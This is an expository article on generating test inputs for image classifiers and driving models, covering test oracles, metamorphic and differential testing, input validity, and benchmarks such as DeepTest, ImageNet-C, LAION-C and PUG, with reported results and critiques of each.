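# Generating Test Cases for Deep Learning Models: Synthetic Data, Data Augmentation and Guided Search

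## What a generated test case is and when a failure counts

Test input generation means creating new inputs, usually with software, to examine how a trained machine-learning model behaves on data that nobody collected for it. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. Their behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Researchers usually study image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits.

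Developers normally test an image classifier by splitting a collection of labelled images. They train it on one part and measure its accuracy, the percentage of images it labels correctly, on a part not used in training. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a reported accuracy of 99.46%. In one configuration, a search program altered 99 digit images step by step, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. For every one of them, it produced an image that the classifier labelled differently.

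A model can have high accuracy and still fail easily because its test images come from the same collection as its training images, and any collection is small compared with the range of possible images. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, holds 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are $256^{784}$ possible images of that size, a number almost 1,900 digits long. Nearly all of them look like static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that meaningful pictures occupy a tiny portion of this space, which makes generating tests difficult because a careless change can easily produce a meaningless image. But even that tiny portion contains far more ways of writing a 9 than 70,000 images can show.

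A random split also tends to miss rare combinations. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early testing tool of the same name, gives the example of a network that separates faces from cars but misclassifies faces with red noses. An ordinary sample of photographs will hardly ever reveal this error, because few photographs show a face with a red nose. The tool also found a steering network that correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

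Test data can also come from a different source than the training data. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, argues for continued testing after release partly because test data usually fail to represent future data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compared two network designs on chest X-rays showing pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. One design did better on the source dataset and the other did better on an outside dataset, so a hospital that chose by score on held-out source images would have picked the worse model for the new site.

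### The parts of a test

A test case needs an input and a rule, called the oracle, for deciding whether the output is wrong. The trained network is called the model under test, the tool that makes new inputs is called a test input generator, and the labelled example from which a new input starts is called its seed.

A failure is an output that the oracle marks as wrong. A fault is the weakness in the network behind it, and one fault can cause thousands of failures. If the steering network mishandles dim light, it may fail on every darkened picture of a left-hand bend. Pei and colleagues warn that a search only for differing outputs may find many manifestations of the same root cause. In ordinary software, a failing test leads the programmer towards a line of code. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that with a language model, the cause may lie in billions of parameters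 fitted to data that the tester never saw.

Most generators rely on one number from the classifier's output. The network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive values that sum to 1:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest value is the prediction, and testers read that value as confidence. Confidence is a good measure of how close a prediction is to changing. A picture with 0.55 on "9" and 0.40 on "4" is closer to a new label than one with 0.99 on "9". But high confidence is not a reliable sign that the prediction is right, so it cannot replace an oracle. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) studied classifiers that abstain on inputs where they are unsure, using increasingly corrupted photographs and cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data. As the data moved further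 from the training set, abstaining no longer filtered out the difficult inputs, and the classifiers became over-confidently wrong.

Generators also differ in how much access they have to the model. White-box access lets a tester read the activations of individual neurons and compute gradients, which measure how much an output changes when each pixel changes slightly. A white-box generator uses gradients to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses them to adjust the weights. Black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. Papers in this field usually count the softmax values as output, so a "black-box" tool gets more detailed information than it would from the many deployed systems that return only a label.

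### Judging an output without a label

Unlike the images in an ordinary test set, a newly generated image has no human label, and paying someone to label each one would cancel much of the benefit of generating it. This lack of a known correct answer is called the oracle problem, and it predates deep learning. Zhang and colleagues recall the old remark that nobody would need to write a program to find answers that were already available.

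The most common way to label a generated input is to give it the seed's label. A tester takes an image of a 9, thins its strokes a little, and assumes that the result is still a 9. If the classifier labels it a 4, the test counts as a failure. This oracle is the strongest kind available because it specifies the correct label, but the procedure doesn't check that the image still shows a 9. Smaller changes make the assumption safer, but they also keep every test close to an example the tester already had.

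The assumption is weaker when the seed is itself synthetic. Maryam and colleagues took some of their seeds from real test images labelled by people. They produced others with generative models, using a class name or a text prompt, so the "known" label was only the one they had requested. Before the search began, they checked whether the classifier under test agreed with the requested label, but its agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct.

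Another option is to run several models on the same input and look for disagreement. Software engineers call this differential testing, and Pei and colleagues brought it to deep learning with DeepXplore. If three models classify a picture of a digit as "9" and a fourth classifies it as "4", at least one is wrong, provided that the picture has a single correct label. No one needs to know that label in advance. However, *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) observes that disagreement does not identify the faulty model. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote where they needed a label, which assumes that the majority is usually right. In tasks such as steering, disagreement may not indicate an error, because two slightly different angles may both be safe.

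The method also misses errors that all the models share. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this but considered it a minor problem, arguing that most networks are built and trained independently. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found otherwise when running the method. Some wrong outputs passed because every model gave the same wrong label, and the method flagged some correct outputs as wrong. Teams that build models for the same task may use the same methods and make the same mistakes.

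Recent measurements cast doubt on the assumption that language models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Majority voting did not solve the problem in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Both studies tested text models on exam questions, and image classifiers may share fewer errors. Still, anyone who treats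 agreement between models as proof of correctness now has to show that their errors are independent.

In practice, the tester also needs at least two good models for the task, and they must differ enough to disagree. When Pei and colleagues compared two small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image, their tool found no disagreement within 1,000 iterations. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after about 257 iterations on average.

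A tester with one model and no labels can still check whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another. In the classic example from ordinary software, someone testing a sine program may not know the sine of a particular number, but $\sin(x)$ must equal $\sin(\pi - x)$, so the program has a bug if the two results disagree. This kind of link between a change in the input and the expected change in the output is called a metamorphic relation. Most relations for neural networks state that the output should stay about the same. For example, a steering angle should barely change when rain appears in the picture, and a sentence's sentiment should not change when the sentence is paraphrased. Other relations predict a specific change in the output. One relation can be applied to any number of inputs, which Terragni considers its main economic advantage, since it only has to be written once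 and no test needs a label.

A broken relation shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. An unbroken relation shows even less, because a classifier that labels every picture "3" passes every stability test. The relation itself may also not hold for the altered input, since a paraphrase can change the meaning and heavy rain can be a good reason to steer differently. Terragni's group manually checked 937 violations from language models and found that about 62% were genuine. Results can be better for images of road scenes. Zhang and colleagues report a study that detected errors in unlabelled driving data with a precision of 0.94 by comparing the classifications of similar images.

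Giving a generated input its seed's label amounts to a stability test in which the model's answer on the seed is known to be right. If the model answers differently on the generated input, the tester can conclude that the second answer is wrong, provided the label is still correct for that input.

### One digit, three outcomes

Suppose a generator turns a seed image of a 9 into three pictures, and the classifier labels none of them "9". Under the seed-label oracle, all three count as failures. Maryam and colleagues show three such pictures, and the differences are easy to see.

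In one picture, a person still sees a 9. The classifier's error is a true misclassification because the input is valid and its original label is still correct.

Another picture has lost the curve that closes its loop and now looks like a 4. It is still a clear digit, so the input is valid, but the alteration has changed the correct label. If the classifier outputs "4", it is right and the oracle is wrong to report a failure. If it outputs "7", the error is real, but the oracle flagged it by comparing the output with a label that no longer applies.

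The remaining picture is a smear that no one would call a digit, so there is no correct label against which to judge the classifier's answer. A conventional program can reject bad input, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a digit classifier accepts any grid of pixels of the right size and must return one of ten labels. Likewise, an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will name an animal.

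Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. Validity therefore depends on human judgement and on the task. The car, for example, is a valid input for a vehicle classifier. Label preservation also requires that the altered picture still belong to the same class as its seed.

Realism is how closely an input resembles what the model will receive in use, and Riccio and Tonella distinguish it from validity. A 9 with a small square of random pixels pasted into the corner is valid and has kept its label, but a bank's cheque scanner may never produce one. The car photograph is realistic but invalid for the animal classifier. A true misclassification of an unrealistic input reveals something about the network, but whether it matters to the network's users is a separate judgement.

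How failures are counted can greatly change a result. Maryam and colleagues found 99 failures from 99 digits, but human assessors confirmed 36 of them as valid digits that had kept their class.

### Representing an input and choosing the next one

How a generator stores and alters an input, and how it picks which alteration to try, largely determine what it can find. Riccio and Tonella sort generators into those that edit pixels, those that use a generative model and those that use an explicit model of the input. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses essentially the same three families. Both groupings cover only how inputs are represented, and nearly any way of picking alterations will work with any of the three.

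Pixels are the most direct representation. They need no extra machinery, but almost any change to them moves the image towards noise. An explicit model instead describes the input by a few meaningful quantities. DeepJanus, one of the tools that Riccio and Tonella tested, stores a digit as curves with control points, shifts the points, and draws the result back into pixels. Shifting a point bends a stroke and leaves the background clean. This approach requires a good model of the domain, and Riccio and Tonella could not find a suitable one for complex photographs. Driving simulators offer similar but broader control, producing a whole scene from settings for the road, the weather and the traffic.

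The remaining representation comes from generative models, networks that learn from example images how to produce new ones. Each image corresponds to a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the space of all these vectors is the latent space. In one of the models Maryam and colleagues used, a latent vector of only 100 numbers represents a 784-pixel image of a digit. A small step in latent space can change slant, pose or colour across the whole image and still produce a plausible example, which is hard to achieve by editing pixels one at a time.

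A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that vector. The networks are trained to rebuild images accurately and to keep the latent vectors close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so neighbouring vectors tend to decode into similar images. A tester can encode a real, labelled image, change its vector slightly and decode the result.

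A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator. The generator turns random vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, so the generator has to make more realistic images. These are often sharper than a VAE's, but training is unstable and the generator may end up producing only a narrow range of images. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a tester can request an image of a specific digit, such as a 9.

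To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to images over many steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then start from fresh noise and gradually refine it into a new image. Stable Diffusion, the model that Maryam and colleagues adapted, follows a text prompt as it does this. Stable Diffusion took about a second to generate a digit, while the VAE and the GAN each took less than a thousandth of a second.

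A generator can choose alterations at random or work through a planned set, such as every type of blur at five strengths. It can also use feedback, running the model under test on each candidate and using the result to decide what to try next. This feedback may be a gradient if testers have white-box access, while those with black-box access often use a genetic algorithm.

The version in Maryam and colleagues' experiments shows the mechanics. The program starts from one seed vector and makes 25 slightly different copies by adding random noise. It turns each vector into an image, runs the classifier and computes a fitness score,

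$$f(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

the confidence in the expected class minus the highest confidence in any other. For a picture with 0.90 on "9" and 0.07 on "4" the score is 0.83. Lower is better for the search, and a negative score means that another class has overtaken "9". The program keeps the ten lowest-scoring vectors and refills the population by crossover, joining the front part of one vector to the back part of another, and by mutation, adding fresh noise. If a round brings no progress, it doubles the size of the noise. It stops at the first negative score or after 250 rounds.

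That score doesn't measure whether the picture still shows a 9. A search can lower it by exposing a weakness in the classifier or by turning the 9 into a 4, and the program can't distinguish the two.

The table gives an example for each combination of the two choices.

| Representation | At random | Systematically | By feedback from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Random noise or rotation | Each type of blur at five strengths | Gradient steps from a seed image, as in DeepXplore |
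| Explicit model | Random shifts of a digit's control points | Fixed shifts of each control point in turn | Search over control points, as in DeepJanus |
| Latent vector | Fresh draws from a generative model | Even steps between two vectors | The genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues |
| Simulator settings | Random weather and traffic | Every pairing of weather and time of day | Search for settings in which the car leaves its lane |

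Data augmentation alters existing examples by simple rules and mostly falls in the random and systematic cells of the pixel row. Synthetic data usually means data from generative models or simulators without feedback. Guided search covers the whole right-hand column. These categories overlap, since a guided search over latent vectors also produces synthetic data, some of which starts from existing examples.

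Inputs chosen without regard to the model's answers can be used to estimate how well it will perform under new conditions, if they resemble those conditions. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) estimated this for medical classifiers using synthetic images that represented a change of scanner or of the patient's recorded sex. For chest X-rays, the estimated change in performance matched the direction of the change on real images in every scanner comparison and in 83% of the comparisons by sex. A guided search cannot give such an estimate directly, because it picks inputs that are likely to make the model fail. Finding 99 failures from 99 seeds shows that the search can reach a failure from each seed, but not how often a user would encounter one.

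### Testing is not the same as attacking

Guided search over pixels closely resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone flips the model's label with a change too small for a person to notice. Similar techniques can serve security testing, which examines what a hostile person could do, or functional testing, which examines whether the system does its job on the inputs it will get in ordinary use. Riccio and Tonella argue that pixel perturbations suit security testing better, because such patterns seldom occur in the field unless an attacker or a broken camera produces them.

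If a change to an image is imperceptible, the original label is almost certainly still correct. Testers lose that assurance when they introduce different handwriting, new lighting or an unfamiliar pose, and Pei and colleagues note that larger perturbations ordinarily require someone to look at the image.

Merabishvili and colleagues make a related distinction between robustness testing, which applies changes that keep the meaning, and generalization testing, which looks for new valid inputs near or across the model's decision boundaries. Inputs close to a boundary, where the model is almost equally confident in two classes, are useful for testing because a small change flips the prediction. But people may also hesitate over these images. A shape halfway between a 9 and a 4 may have no label that a person could assign with confidence, in which case the classifier's prediction can't be counted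 as wrong. Merabishvili and colleagues therefore screen their candidates automatically and then have people look at every image that passes.

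## Altering existing examples

Developers routinely crop, mirror or otherwise alter training images so that a network learns to ignore such changes, a practice called data augmentation. Testers make the same alterations after training to check whether the network still answers correctly. But if a network that trained on blurred pictures passes a blur test, the tester learns that the training worked and little about how the network handles changes that were not in its training data.

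To build such a test, the tester picks a transformation $T$, such as rotation, limits its strength $s$, applies it to a seed $x$ and checks a metamorphic relation. For a classifier $f$, the relation is that the class stays the same:

$$f(T_s(x)) = f(x)$$

A tester who has the seed's label can put it on the right-hand side instead.

A steering model $g$ returns an angle, so the relation includes a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

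$$|g(T_s(x)) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

With a tolerance of 2 degrees, a model that steers 5 degrees left on a clear road passes if it steers between 3 and 7 degrees left on the same road in rain. Under other relations, the output should change. For example, mirroring a picture of an empty road should turn a left-hand steering angle into an equal right-hand one.

### Kinds of alteration

Geometric changes move each pixel from position $p$ to $Ap + t$, where the matrix $A$ rotates, stretches or slants the picture and $t$ shifts it. A shifted picture of a cat still shows a cat, but shifting a road picture sideways makes the car appear to be elsewhere in its lane, so a good driver might steer differently.

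Brightness and contrast changes replace each pixel value $v$ with $\alpha v + \beta$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, adding 100 turns every pixel above 155 pure white, which erases detail in the bright areas. Blurring typically replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and a wider neighbourhood gives a stronger blur.

Noise changes pixels at random. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) links three kinds of noise to physical causes. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which scatters coloured pixels over the picture.

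Simulated weather adds fog, frost, snow or rain to a scene. A simple version ignores distance when adding the effect, although real fog hides a distant car more than a near one.

Learned edits use a generative model to redraw the whole scene. A GAN can learn how snow changes a street by training on sunny and snowy photographs. A diffusion model can add some noise to a photograph and then remove it while following a prompt such as "the same street in snow". Adding more noise allows larger changes to the weather, but also to the street itself. Unlike a simple filter, learned edits can darken the sky and whiten the roadside together, but no setting guarantees that the road keeps its shape.

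### How strength affects the label

The limit on how strongly a seed can be altered largely determines whether the tester can still trust its label. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when rotated by 10 degrees, but it becomes a 9 when rotated by 180. A tester who allows any rotation will report correct answers as failures, while one who allows only 2 degrees will probably find very few failures.

How far an example can be altered depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a bird still shows a bird, whereas a mirrored 3 is no longer a digit and a mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. Testers often set the limit by judgement. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used the middle of five corruption strengths because earlier work had found the weakest too weak and the strongest too strong.

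### DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, to their knowledge the first systematic, automated tool for testing cars driven by neural networks. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by the online school Udacity.

DeepTest applies seven simple transformations to images. It shifts them by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, enlarges them 1.5 to 6 times, rotates them by 3 to 30 degrees, slants them, blurs them, brightens them and raises their contrast. It also adds fog and rain with Adobe Photoshop filters.

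For each altered picture, DeepTest compares the network's angle $\theta_{ti}$ with the human label $\hat{\theta}_i$ of the seed. It reports an error when the picture breaks this rule:

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. Tian and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ for their main results. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees, and Rambo's mean squared error was 0.05. If that error is on the same scale, Rambo can deviate from the label by up to 12.5 degrees under this rule, and Epoch, with an error of 0.10, by almost 18 degrees. Because the rule allows larger deviations for less accurate networks, the error counts for the three networks are not directly comparable.

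Large rotations and shifts can change the correct angle, so a second rule keeps a simple transformation at a given strength only if the network's average error on the altered pictures stays within $\epsilon$ of its average error on the originals. The main results use $\epsilon = 0.03$. This rule reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real faults. If a network goes wrong on nearly every slightly darkened picture, its average error rises sharply and the rule discards that level of darkening.

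DeepTest also combines transformations by greedy search, which keeps any step that brings an immediate gain. It takes a seed picture, applies two randomly chosen transformations at random strengths, and measures neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that the tests have activated. If the new picture raises coverage, DeepTest keeps it and tries the same two transformations again before others. The new picture also becomes a starting point for further changes, so alterations can accumulate. After a set number of failed attempts, the search moves on to another picture.

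Tian and colleagues summarise the result as more than 1,000 erroneous behaviours, but their detailed counts add up to 6,339. They checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130 to be false positives, where the network's steering was safe.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
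| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Greedy combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

Rambo's errors in fog account for 65% of all the reports and may well come from a single fault. (One sentence in the paper swaps the totals for fog and rain, but the paper's tables agree with each other.) The false-positive rate is 8% among simple transformations, but the fog results bring the overall rate down to 2%. One published example is a picture shifted by 50 pixels in each direction, which can alter the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues call their own check subjective and approximate.

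The totals also depend heavily on the tolerance. DeepTest reports 39,690 errors with $\lambda = 1$ and 3,464 with $\lambda = 10$. For simple transformations, the count falls from 23,391 to 3. A failure count from such a tool therefore means little unless the tolerance is reported too.

Finally, Tian and colleagues retrained one network, Epoch, on altered frames from a driving recording. They added fog and rain to the frames, put a random 66% of the results into the training data, and tested the network on the rest and on the unaltered versions. The summary figure, an accuracy improvement of "up to 46%", is for the rain frames, where mean squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.07. The error fell from 0.18 to 0.10, or 44%, on the fog frames and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered ones.

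Neighbouring frames in a recording look almost the same, so a random split probably put near-copies of the test pictures into the training data. After retraining, Epoch had a lower error in artificial rain than on the clear originals, which would be odd if it had only learned to cope with rain. The experiment included no pictures of real rain or fog, so it can't show whether retraining would help in either.

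### Weather learned from video

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic. Its fog resembled a dimmed picture mixed with smoke, and its rain was just lines drawn over a dry scene, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. They argued that when a network fails on such a picture, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

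Their tool, also called DeepRoad, learns what snow and rain look like from real footage. They took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of heavy rain from YouTube videos, and paired each set with sunny frames from Udacity's recordings. The snowy and sunny frames didn't have to show the same road. One network encodes a sunny frame as a latent vector, and another turns that vector into a snowy frame. Training also requires that converting the snowy frame back recovers the original, which encourages the networks to preserve the road.

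DeepRoad then gives the sunny and the snowy frame to the same steering model and counts an inconsistency when the two steering angles differ by more than a set bound. It found thousands of inconsistencies in three Udacity models. The images look more convincing than DeepTest's, but the evidence for their realism is a visual comparison by the researchers who made them. The relation is also weaker than DeepTest's because it doesn't use the human label, so a model passes if it makes the same mistake in sunshine and in snow.

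### Fixed sets of corrupted images

If every team picks its own alterations and strengths, nobody can compare the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore published ImageNet-C, a fixed set of altered pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 15 types of corruption:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
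- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every picture. The seed's label serves as the oracle throughout.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich score each one relative to AlexNet, an early image classifier. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

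$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

usually written as a percentage. If AlexNet's five error rates on fog add up to 350 points and another network's add up to 175, the second network scores 50 on fog. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

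ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but it also did better on clean ones, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score that subtracts the clean error before dividing. On that measure they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, because the newer networks lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet when the pictures were corrupted.

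They also released ImageNet-P, which tests stability without using labels. Each picture becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames with small changes between them, such as a sideways shift of one pixel per frame. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes along the sequence.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their test set and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on one type of blur did not necessarily perform well on others, so such training could raise the score without making the network more robust in general.

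Scores have improved greatly since. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better, for a classifier built on the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 image model. It reports 24.1 for the model's predecessor and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, a competing model. If these figures are mean corruption errors, the usual measure, 19.6 is about a quarter of ResNet-50's score.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, doubt that ImageNet-C scores still measure how well models handle unfamiliar pictures, as they were meant to. Large models now train on photographs from the web, which often contain blur, noise and JPEG damage. Li and colleagues easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of web images. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions.

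LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. They rebuild the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, cover it with stickers, break it into bent vertical lines, overlay geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways, or impose a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The accuracy of 58 vision models varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most distortions, though people did better on the vertical lines at their strongest setting.

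Li and colleagues raised the top strength until either people or a standard model did no better than guessing. To show that the pictures still contained enough information to identify the object, they trained a model on the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. A computer can therefore often recover the label, but they think the retrained model probably relied on cues that people don't use. A picture that no person can label is not a valid test in the sense used here, even if a network can classify it.

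Small models still perform poorly on other successors to ImageNet-C. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small, accelerated image models on two harder sets at the highest severity. Average accuracy was 47% to 51% on ImageNet-C̄, which has ten other corruptions, and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12.

### Do synthetic scores predict performance on real changes?

A corruption benchmark is most useful if models that do well on it also do well when real conditions change. To test whether they do, Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Some conditions used altered pictures, and others used unaltered pictures from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

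Models that are more accurate on ordinary test pictures also tend to be more accurate on everything else. Taori and colleagues therefore separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the ordinary test set, and defined effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ordinary}}(f))$$

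If the curve predicts 70% for a model and it reaches 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

Effective robustness to image corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to real changes better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur were not much more robust on new datasets, so the link doesn't seem to be causal. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

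Agnihotri and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for driving scenes. They tested models that label every pixel of a street picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Average performance on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog.

The two results can be reconciled. Agnihotri and colleagues did not adjust for accuracy on clean pictures, so a generally better model would tend to score higher on both of their measures. A strong correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the corruption scores add anything to the clean ones. Taori and colleagues tested this directly and found that the corruption scores added little. The tasks also differ. ImageNetV2 doesn't deliberately include bad weather, so performance under simulated snow is less likely to predict results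 on it than results on a snowy street.

Even for weather, how well artificial changes match real conditions depends on the type. The correlation between results was 0.867 for artificial and real snow, but 0.349 for artificial and real fog and 0.270 for changed brightness and real night. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. DeepTest made its fog with different software, but these figures are a reason to be cautious about the 4,448 errors it reported in fog. A tester who wants to know how a car will behave in fog or at night still needs pictures taken in those conditions.

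### How far an alteration can go

Altered pictures keep most of the content of their seeds, however many a tester makes. One DeepTest experiment applied seven transformations, at ten settings each, to 100 road pictures, which produced 7,000 test images of the same 100 stretches of road. LAION-C's roughly 131,000 images come from 4,368 photographs. Adding fog to a picture of a street doesn't add a cyclist or a junction, and blurring a handwritten 9 doesn't show how another person would write it.

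A stronger blur or rotation usually makes an image's label doubtful long before it produces a different scene. Learned edits can change more, but a tester who wants to keep the original label has to stop them from changing whatever determines it. Any gap in the original collection therefore tends to carry over to the tests. If the collection has no pictures of roadworks, altering the pictures it does have won't reliably supply them.

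## Drawing new labelled examples without search

A tester whose collection has no pictures of roadworks can make some with a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a 3D scene, or by prompting a generative model. With either method, the tester chooses the label first and then makes a picture to match it, rather than labelling the picture afterwards as with collected photographs.

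The tester lists the attributes to vary, such as the object, the background and the lighting, and generates a set number of pictures for each condition. The tester then filters out the bad pictures, runs the model on the rest and reports its accuracy for each condition. Because the model's results don't affect which pictures are generated, they can be used to estimate how often it fails. If it fails on 200 of 1,000 realistic pictures of roadworks at night, its failure rate in that condition is probably about 20%. But this is a slow way to find failures. If a model fails on one picture in 1,000, the tester needs about 1,000 pictures to find each failure.

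An overall accuracy figure also depends on how common each condition is. Suppose a model is 95% accurate in clear weather and 60% accurate in snow. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 77.5%, but if it snows on a tenth of journeys, the expected accuracy is 91.5%.

### Rendered scenes

Labels on rendered images are correct by construction because the tester places the object in the scene. In *PUG* (2023), researchers at Meta and the Montreal institute Mila built several test sets with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. PUG: Animals has 215,040 pictures, one for each combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. Two pictures can therefore differ only in background, so if a network recognises an elephant on a road but misses the same elephant in a museum, the background is responsible. Two photographs of real elephants would differ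 in many other ways.

PUG: ImageNet changes one factor at a time, so it needs only 88,328 pictures to cover 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, but it can't show how two changes act together. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on rendered pictures in which one factor varies.

| Classifier | Photographs | Size | Texture | Background | Lighting |
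|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |

ViT-Base is slightly better than Swin on photographs and much worse on every rendered factor. Across all the models tested, *PUG* reports no statistically significant relationship between scores on photographs and scores on rendered pictures. The fall from over 80% to these figures doesn't measure the effect of size or texture alone, because the rendered pictures are also computer graphics. Comparing models on the same rendered pictures is safer, though one model may score higher only because it handles computer graphics better.

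Another set, PUG: SPAR, tests vision-language models, which match pictures with text. It checks in turn whether a model recognises the background, one animal, two animals, and where the animals are. For pictures of two animals side by side, the models had to choose between the correct caption and one with the animals swapped. The models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, chose correctly 53% to 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

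### Pictures made from text

A renderer can show only objects that someone has modelled in 3D. Text-to-image models can take almost any description as input, but the image sometimes doesn't match part of it.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, prompted Stable Diffusion for familiar objects in unusual forms and places, such as a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack or a leather one. They paired each of 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for a total of 61,811 combinations. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, was 94% to 96% accurate on the resulting pictures, compared with 75% on ImageNet photographs, perhaps because Stable Diffusion tends to draw a single, prominent object. Zhang and colleagues wanted a difficult test set, so they then filtered the pictures heavily.

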